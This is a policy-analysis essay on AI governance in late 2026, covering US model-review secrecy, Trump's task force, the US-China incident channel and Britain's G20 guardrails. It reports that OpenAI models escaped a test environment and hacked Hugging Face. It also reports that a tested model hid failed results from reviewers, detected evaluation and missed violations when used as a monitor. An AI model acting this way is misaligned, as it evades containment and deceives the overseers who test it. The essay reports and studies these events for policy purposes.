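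One argument against putting the NSA's director in charge is that the agency specialises in codes, spies and hacking, so its director is likely to judge models by those dangers. Classification makes that judgement hard to correct, because outside scientists cannot check whether the test measures the right thing. The AI Now Institute notes that only participating companies will see the details of the rules. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced in September that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, had sued for information about the framework.

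Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a president who, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. A developer that needs officials' goodwill to release its products has a reason to keep quiet about abuses, and possibly about dangers too.

The effect on foreign testers may matter most for existential risk. Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies loss of control, tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. A policy that treats foreign access as the threat could exclude the institute, and Conner's question about sharing models with other governments had no public answer in October. If the framework, which was adopted to make frontier models safer, forbids such sharing, it would stop one of the few official bodies that look for loss of control from testing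 them.

On the evidence up to early September, the case against is stronger. Security framing got the government to act, but officials announced no wider review even after the OpenAI escape gave them an obvious reason for one. They may have widened it in secret, but then other governments cannot copy the tests, and Trump's successor could drop them without outsiders noticing.

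## Washington and Beijing respond to warnings from AI developers, September to December 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies warned that their own technology was advancing too fast, and two of the companies slowed their work. Trump dismissed the danger, but within a month he had hosted the companies at the White House, created a task force and agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these measures legally required a developer to test a model, report an accident or delay a release.

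### Developers call for a slower pace

Concern had been growing since July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over what he considered reckless risks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A senior safety researcher at the same company put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" in the next decade at 10 percent, though other experts would put it far lower.

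Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then announced a precautionary slowdown and urged the industry to "pace the frontier". He warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which would endanger national security. Amodei therefore shared part of Trump's worry and had a reason not to slow down alone for long. Sam Altman slowed OpenAI's development too, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that the leaders of Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, were also calling for a slower race.

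Amodei and Altman had both signed the one-sentence extinction warning of May 2023, but signing required no sacrifice. Slowing their own development is better evidence that they meant what they said, because they could lose customers and their lead, though outsiders can't easily measure how much work either company gave up.

On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. The Council can impose binding obligations on states, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

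### Trump's case for racing China

Trump first responded in Ireland on 13 September. He blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", Basu reports, and said "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he had also called the danger a hoax and insisted that he alone should regulate AI.

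Trump took the same position during the week of the UN General Assembly, when more than 20 leaders and ministers called for mandatory testing of frontier models. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's.

Trump's argument about winning assumes that the country that builds the most powerful AI can control it. If it can, falling behind China could be the greater danger, and slowing down would be a mistake. But if nobody can control it, the winner would simply be the first country to lose control. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely each outcome is. Trump gave no reason for ruling out loss of control.

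Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks made a better argument, which was that if OpenAI and Anthropic think development is too fast, they can slow down without asking Washington to restrain their competitors. Other Trump allies suspected that the big companies wanted rules that would protect their lead. That suspicion is reasonable in general, since an established company can afford compliance costs that might ruin a new one. But OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down before any rule required them to, which makes it less plausible in their case.

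Sacks's advice also leaves most of the danger in place. As an illustration, suppose four laboratories each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 3.9 percent (1 − 0.99⁴). If one laboratory stops, the chance falls to about 3.0 percent. That laboratory gives up all its progress and may lose customers to its rivals, but the danger falls by only about a quarter. A rule that applied to all four would reduce the risk much more without changing which laboratory is ahead. The same reasoning applies to countries. An American slowdown would do little about risks from Chinese laboratories, which is as much a reason to seek an agreement with Beijing as a reason to race.

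### Thune's guardrails and the Democrats' divisions

John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, disagreed with Trump publicly but mildly. When reporters asked him on 14 September whether AI was an existential threat to humanity, he replied that there were "potential consequential risks". He said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." He also asked for a "light touch", said the United States was in a race with China, and complained that some people always talk about the worst case.

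Thune had already worked with Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, on a bill that would require companies to test frontier models for catastrophic risks, report and guard against those risks, and accept federal oversight. As a statute, it would be harder to undo than Biden's reporting order. Kight and colleagues reported that Thune was working with Ted Cruz to reintroduce the bill "hopefully soon". Cruz had attacked AI safety standards in 2025, so his involvement suggests that some Republicans objected more to rules about speech and bias than to rules about catastrophe.

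House Republicans were more reluctant. Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium and agreed with Sacks that the companies could slow themselves down. He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", but he first wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the laboratories to meet. Johnson had said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot, and told reporters that Congress was not the expert on the subject.

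Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but not on what to do. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted to slow development, and Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Basu describes a wide range of proposals:

- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators.
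- Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to compel testimony.
- Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews.

Kingdon's theory explains much of the stalemate. Developers had drawn attention to the problem, but legislators had not settled on a solution, and the president could veto whatever they passed. Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable in 2026 and probably would be until early 2029. The Associated Press, in PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), wrote of "political intransigence" in Washington, which describes Trump well but is less fair to Thune.

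A few other Republicans also took the danger seriously. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan in November, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". But by December Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

### What changed on 29 September

On 29 September, executives of major AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord. They called for stronger internal controls and reviews of AI models, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Several companies had been slow to keep the voluntary promises they made in Seoul in 2024.

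Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, gave Curi the administration's case for relying on companies to police themselves. He and other officials think that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have legal consequences comparable to those of government oversight. Under securities law, investors may be able to sue if an auditor tells a board that a model is unsafe and the company tells investors the opposite, so the board would have a good reason to take the audit seriously.

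Securities law mainly punishes companies for misleading investors. A company that honestly discloses a danger may still be free to take the risk. People who do not own shares would get little protection, and no lawsuit could compensate anyone for human extinction. Government oversight can stop a release before any harm occurs, as Lutnick's export-control letter to Anthropic showed in June.

Trump signed a separate executive order that day, which the White House titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". This applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to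 draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The deadline was 28 November, though only Congress could write the definition into law.

Trump's order therefore gave new duties to civil servants but none to developers. Its broad definition of "superintelligence" could still confuse the debate about existential risk. Researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, but under the order it also covers a program that sorts a tax office's mail. A senator who proposes to ban superintelligence means the system researchers describe, but a federal official could reasonably read the proposal as a ban on all AI.

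*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December instead of "superintelligence", although Trump had called people who did not use the new term "the enemy". When Trump explained on 4 December why he preferred the term, he added, "Sometimes it might be too super," and said people had to be a little careful with that. The remark was vague, but it was a concession from a president who had called the danger a hoax.

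In June, Trump's officials restricted Anthropic's models within three days of their release because they thought foreign spies might misuse them. In September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned about the technology itself, Trump gave them a voluntary accord. He wanted to beat China on both occasions. Restricting foreign access served that aim, while a general slowdown seemed to threaten it. The cases also differed in scope, since officials had two particular products to restrict in June but faced a warning about a whole industry in September.

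### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He asked it to coordinate federal work on AI so that the United States would keep its lead, and to consult consumers, religious organisations, public-interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Accounts differ on who leads the task force. Xinhua names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as leader, but also lists Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael of the Pentagon among the officials leading it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says Clayton and Ferguson lead it together. The vice president, the defence secretary, the treasury secretary and Sacks are also members.

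The group had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. These terms do not prevent the group from recommending compulsory tests for loss of control, and few earlier federal bodies had such senior members.

Kupor told Curi that Trump had explicitly ordered the group not to hold up innovation and to keep America ahead "while finding a safe path forward". Kupor thought fixed legislation would soon be obsolete, and suggested that the group might divide regulation among existing agencies. Trump's orders and Kupor's views make a new statute or a general slowdown unlikely.

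Clayton can give the president secret information about Chinese laboratories. But his appointment raises the same doubt as the National Security Agency director's role in model review, because an intelligence chief has less reason to look for a fault in an American model that no enemy is using. Curi reported that the Commerce Department's existing reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI models had been extended to Google's. That extension may have mattered more to developers than the accord or the new name.

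### Two texts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington for three days in late September. In his opening remarks on 24 September he said AI should remain "always under human control", as he had in Shanghai in July. The two governments then published almost identical terms for cooperation on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces.

| Point | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
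|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government kept "AI" throughout its version. The difference is harmless if both terms cover the whole technology; if a Chinese official took "super intelligence" in its usual sense, though, the American version would apply only to systems more capable than people and would not cover an accident with an ordinary model.

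Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange because officials had already held one. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade talks, held in the United States shortly before the summit (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had concentrated on the warning channel in those meetings. Trade negotiators are a convenient group to start with because they have a working relationship and meet regularly. But they are not experts on how models behave, and tariffs can easily push AI off their agenda.

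The channel could be useful in a few kinds of emergency. If the models that escaped in July had attacked a hospital network in Shanghai instead of an American website, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might have suspected the US government. A prompt call explaining that a company had lost control of its models could have prevented retaliation. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War for this reason.

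For that to work, the company would have to notice the escape and tell its own government. The government would then have to tell a rival that an American system was out of control, which would be embarrassing and might reveal what the system could do. Officials would be tempted to wait. Clear rules about what to report, and how fast, would make delay harder to excuse. Berkowitz found it unclear which kinds of incident would prompt a warning and what the warnings would contain. On 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

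### What happened in November

Beijing was willing to keep talking but gave few details. On 28 September the foreign ministry said it was ready to continue the dialogue, though it wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). On 8 October a reporter asked when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department without naming it (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

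Bessent was more ambitious in a speech on 10 November, saying the two countries would share methods of testing models and try to avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the exchange to cover tests before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command. Those subjects bear directly on loss of control, but Washington would find them awkward to discuss because its own test for frontier models is classified and measures hacking ability.

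Relations worsened just before Trump and Xi met again. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive groups when a reporter asked about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries (第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)).

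The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting there, he also said he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. The two statements are compatible if he meant that he would accept a loose understanding with Xi but not an international body with power over American companies.

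China's account of the meeting also gives little detail. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no specific safety mechanism.

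Bessent reported the most definite result the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This appears to be broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could prevent one kind of catastrophe, a war started by an automated system, but it would not stop a civilian laboratory from losing control of a model. Bessent also described no way for either side to check that the other was complying.

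The two presidents talked about AI in November, as both governments had promised. It is unclear whether their officials also held the detailed exchange on testing that Bessent had described. If they did not, the dialogue had so far consisted of one conversation during trade talks and one between the presidents, who had many other things to discuss.

### Did rivalry block cooperation or produce it?

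Rivalry probably blocked any agreement to slow development, because each government feared that the other would take the lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The chip restrictions of 16 November support her view, as does Bessent's remark four days later that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

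Yet the incident channel makes sense mainly because the two countries are rivals. China might mistake an escaped American model for an act of war, which Canada would be unlikely to do. Other analysts expected the channel to matter more in the long run than the tariff truce, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Some analysts told ABC News that modest steps could lead to deeper cooperation later. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered an October discussion at the Brookings Institution about the practical work to be done.

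Optimists argue, reasonably, that officials who exchange small warnings can learn whether the other side tells the truth, which would help them negotiate limits. But the channel could also replace limits, since each president can now claim to be managing the danger while his country's AI companies continue as before. An early sign that the optimists are right would be a warning that embarrasses the country sending it.

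The developers' warnings may have hastened the September agreement, but they can't be its only cause, because Trump's visit to Beijing in May had already revived discussion of joint guardrails. Both leaders also gave up very little by agreeing. Trump could accept the terms without slowing an American company, and Xi gained the same kind of recognition that China had won at Bletchley.

### The new measures on the four steps

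These scores cover only what each government added between September and early December 2026.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Weak and inconsistent. Trump dismissed the danger, then endorsed undefined "minimum guardrails". | Strong, but mostly repetition. Xi called for human control in Washington and Shenzhen. |
| Dedicated institutions | Partial. The task force must report on risks, but it is temporary and tests nothing. | Weak. China joined the dialogue and the channel, with no known staff for either. |
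| Money | None known | None known |
| Binding duties | None on developers. The accord is voluntary, and the renaming order applies to federal agencies. | None on loss of control. The export controls proposed in October govern who may obtain the technology. |

The American score for institutions could rise if the task force recommends a permanent body with the power to inspect frontier laboratories. A statute like the one Thune and Klobuchar proposed would raise the score for binding duties, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The score for the dialogue depends on both presidents, who were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

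## Britain makes human control of AI a priority, late 2026

Britain was due to take over the presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister that summer, wanted to use the presidency to get governments to agree that people must stay in control of AI, a subject he had come to late.

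### From a reluctant appointment to the United Nations

Burnham admitted that he at first needed persuading to give AI its own minister at the Cabinet table, according to Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarising a Politico analysis. He also said he could hardly believe how much more important the subject had become in his four months as prime minister. On WhatsApp, colleagues who knew more about technology scoffed at the remark. They had a point, since Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model before he took office because it was too good at hacking.

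The minister he appointed, Kanishka Narayan, worked partly from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and what rules required developers to report such an accident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

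The heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace that month, and Burnham took up the subject at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported that he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 year and to seek common principles and standards on transparency and access. He asked delegates to listen to the industry's warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026) reported Burnham's view that governments, rather than technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI.

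Burnham had other aims for AI. In the same speech, he announced a defence partnership on AI with the United States and a centre to deal with disinformation, according to Stan (2026) in *'Rise to this moment'*.

### Ten gaps in British policy

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, published a report on AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach. For example, officials have no statutory power to examine a model and no power to stop a dangerous one, and developers don't have to report incidents. The MPs also wanted stronger safeguards before a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

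One of the gaps, which the EU's AI Act largely shares, concerns how developers train, contain and internally use models. The committee presented safety as a condition of growth, much as von der Leyen had in September. It argued that Britain would benefit fully from AI only if people trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust.

Twelve days later Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other Commons committees. Byrne asked about companies starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham answered by reading from a letter he had received the day before.

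### The institute's letter of 29 November

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind the warning. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

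Faster development leaves less time to examine each model. De Zoete and Burnikell added that people's ability to monitor AI systems could weaken while those systems took over more of the research. The institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released in November, suggest how this could happen. The model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85 percent of runs it suspected that someone was examining it. When it reviewed transcripts that contained known safety violations, it missed them in 19 percent of cases, and in 51 percent when it could also see a model's written reasoning. A company that relies on one model to supervise another could therefore miss many violations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

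The directors were confident about the present, telling Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model act consistently as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems. This lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail.

They were much less sure how far automated research would go, or whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involvement. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". That forecast includes no probability or date, so ministers could quote it to justify either acting or waiting.

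Burnham hedged less than his advisers. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he described a world "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He told the MPs, "We're at the tipping point", according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026).

The evidence on recursive self-improvement is also open to doubt. The figures on automated research come from the companies, and no outsider has audited them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance caused 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version because it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell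 shares to the public, and reports of accelerating progress could raise the share price.

Byrne raised these redactions at the hearing, and Burnham replied by describing his own talks with the laboratories. The redactions show that a prime minister has to take much of the evidence on trust. This is a good argument for independent checks, though it doesn't mean the warning is wrong.

### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

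Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the transcript of the hearing. Burnham proposed four principles, or guardrails, as the start of an international discussion:

- People keep control of AI at every level, can tell when it is going wrong and can intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check whether developers are managing those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
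- AI serves the public good, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The first guardrail is the most important for existential risk and the hardest to turn into a rule. If it means that a model must always do what people want, no frontier model qualifies, since nobody knows how to guarantee that, according to the institute. If it only means that a company must be able to switch a model off, most companies would say they already comply. The second and third are easier to apply, and both match gaps Byrne's committee had identified. The committee's report mentions the power to stop a developer, but Burnham's list does not.

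The fourth could cause trouble with China. Burnham wanted developers to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", but many of the best Chinese models are open.

Burnham wants G20 leaders to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" and sign it at a summit in November 2027. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. He also created and chairs a Cabinet committee on AI, whose job is to pursue the technology's opportunities as well as manage its dangers.

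Two days before the hearing, Burnham asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how worried they were and what governments should do, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI next. King Charles was also bringing AI executives together. Burnham told the MPs that a session at the palace would follow up earlier work at Ditchley Park, a country house that hosts policy conferences. The meeting could not oblige the executives to do anything, but a royal invitation is hard to refuse, and it signalled that the subject was above party politics.

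### Which measures are binding

| Measure | Main danger | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First three guardrails | Loss of control, though incident reports and outside checks also help against cyberattack | None |
| Fourth guardrail | Misuse, including cyberattack | None |
| Manchester Compact | Loss of control | None. Leaders have not negotiated it, and G20 agreements are political promises. |
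| AI Cabinet committee | Both | None on companies. It coordinates ministers. |
| £500 million in the Budget | Both, with no published split | None on companies. It is public spending. |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Cyberattack | Binding once Parliament passes it |

The bill sets tougher security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines if they broke the rules. The only new legal duties in the package therefore fall on organisations that might be attacked, and a developer that lost control of a model would have no comparable duty to report it.

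The £500 million comes on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. It covers tests of frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers could spend most of it on council computer systems and still keep their promise, so the total is a poor guide to how much they will spend on the risk of losing control of AI. But Britain was already well ahead of the United States on testing. ABC News put the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

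Britain therefore had strong official statements, a strong institution and more money than before, but no binding duty on frontier developers. It had been in much the same position when Sunak left office in 2024.

### What changed Burnham's mind

The change of prime minister may only partly explain the shift. Starmer's government had repeatedly delayed its AI bill, and Burnham led the same party in the same Parliament, so comparing the two isolates the leader's effect fairly well. But Burnham had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister and did not arrive with strong convictions about loss of control. Von der Leyen, who had been in office since 2019, also spoke more forcefully about frontier AI that September, so Starmer might have changed course too. Burnham had the advantage of being able to do so without admitting a mistake.

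He himself attributed his intervention more to advice, telling the MPs that it came from conversations with the laboratories, other leaders and the AI Security Institute. He credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". Labour leaders seldom volunteer praise for a Conservative predecessor, so he was probably sincere.

But the letter arrived too late to be the cause. Burnham had promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 in September, and he had called Amodei and Hassabis the day before de Zoete and Burnikell dated their letter. The letter gave him expert backing for a position he had already prepared. The institute also benefits when ministers worry about AI, because worried ministers give it money and influence. Earlier advice from its staff may have mattered more than the letter, which would fit Baumgartner and Jones's theory.

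In late November attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, and the government had to take some services offline. Burnham told the MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. His office wrote more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had. Nobody had yet identified the attackers. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of that rise could come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI.

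He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences because of the attack, which probably also made his warning more urgent. But the attack came two months after the UN speech, so it can't be why he chose AI for the G20. It was also a case of misuse, so it wasn't evidence about loss of control.

The G20 presidency best explains the form of the policy. Britain was due to chair the group whatever Burnham thought about AI, and a presidency needs a theme and something for leaders to sign. Enikos reports that Burnham hoped to copy Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Burnham named the compact after the city he used to represent as mayor of Greater Manchester. But he could have chosen almost any theme, such as trade or health.

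Burnham's own account seems to explain the timing of the September speech better than the four explanations, none of which accounts for it well. He said people inside the laboratories had told him governments needed to intervene. "Even they are becoming worried", he said. A politician's account of his own motives is weak evidence, but this one fits the dates, since the companies' public warnings came days before he spoke at the UN. The presidency then gave him a way to respond without immediately burdening British business, and the institute supplied the technical case.

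### Can Britain be an honest broker?

Burnham told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker". *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was pitching the country for that role. His case rested on Britain's connections. It is America's closest ally, has deep ties to the European Union, works with China, India and Brazil, and has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

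The AI Security Institute gives Britain a better argument. Few governments have anyone who can test a frontier model, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with both American and Chinese developments. Its staff could help define which AI incidents are serious enough to report, a question Washington and Beijing had left open. Britain has also brought the United States and China into an agreement before, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration.

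One argument against Britain as a broker between the United States and China is that Chinese officials have little reason to regard it as neutral, particularly when its prime minister calls it "America's closest ally" and announces a defence partnership with Washington in the same speech. The two powers can also talk without a broker, and had already agreed to do so.

Britain can test AI companies' models only as long as the companies agree. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done this, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Onwurah's letter also raised concerns about Matt Clifford, who had advised Sunak and Starmer on AI. He had taken what she described as a global lobbying role at Anthropic, and he intended to keep chairing a public research agency that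 funds AI work. Other governments may wonder how independent British advice is.

On balance, Britain is better placed to supply technical standards than to settle a dispute between the United States and China. It has expertise in testing models, but very little that either government would make concessions to get.

### Prospects for the compact

The G20 works by consensus, so Donald Trump could block the compact or insist on a weaker text. According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026), Trump's officials were already opposing new oversight bodies in September. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of both the United States and China.

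Burnham seems to have chosen his words with Trump in mind. He talked of guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase", less than two weeks after Trump said he and Xi both favoured minimum guardrails. Shared definitions and quick reporting of incidents would not require a new international body, so Trump could accept them without reversing himself. It would be much harder to persuade him to accept experts, especially foreign ones, inside American laboratories.

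Burnham could also go ahead with whichever countries are willing. They could agree on tests and pool information, but without the United States they would have no direct power over most frontier developers. The most likely result is a text that everyone signs because it requires little, like the declaration in New Delhi. A deadline for reporting incidents, or a right for outside experts to examine models, would be a sign that Burnham had achieved more.

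The timetable is slow given the warning. If AI's share of Anthropic's research really rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, signing in November 2027 could be late.

Burnham could give the institute a legal right to examine models without waiting for Trump or Xi. His government decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A reasonable argument for that order is that developers might delay products in Britain if it acted alone, and a later agreement might require different rules. But the European Union acted alone, and the largest developers still sell there. Britain would also find it easier to ask other governments for independent checks if it required them itself, and its MPs had just published a list of the powers it lacks.

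## Do leaders' priorities decide, or do voters, companies and events?

Burnham said that people inside the AI laboratories had persuaded him to act. If he was right, a leader's aims may matter less than who gets to warn the leader. Voters, dramatic events and the private beliefs of legislators and officials could also matter more than leaders' aims. The best evidence on voters comes from the United States, where pollsters asked about extinction several times and an election followed within two months of the developers' warnings.

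### Americans fear AI but vote on prices

Many Americans tell pollsters that AI could end humanity. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said this was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 63 percent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control. In September 2026, after the developers' warnings, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned.

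Fear did not necessarily grow by 20 points in that year, because the two polls used different questions. Someone can be concerned about a danger and still think it unlikely. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) used a more demanding question and found that 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent). Quinnipiac University found that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent more about AI agents acting on their own. Trump's review of models in June 2026 dealt with hacking and left out loss of control, so it was closer to voters' fears than to those of many researchers.

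YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. In another September poll, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Trump's own voters therefore put less pressure on him than the national figures suggest.

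A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed. Yet Trump had given the companies a voluntary accord the day before the poll came out.

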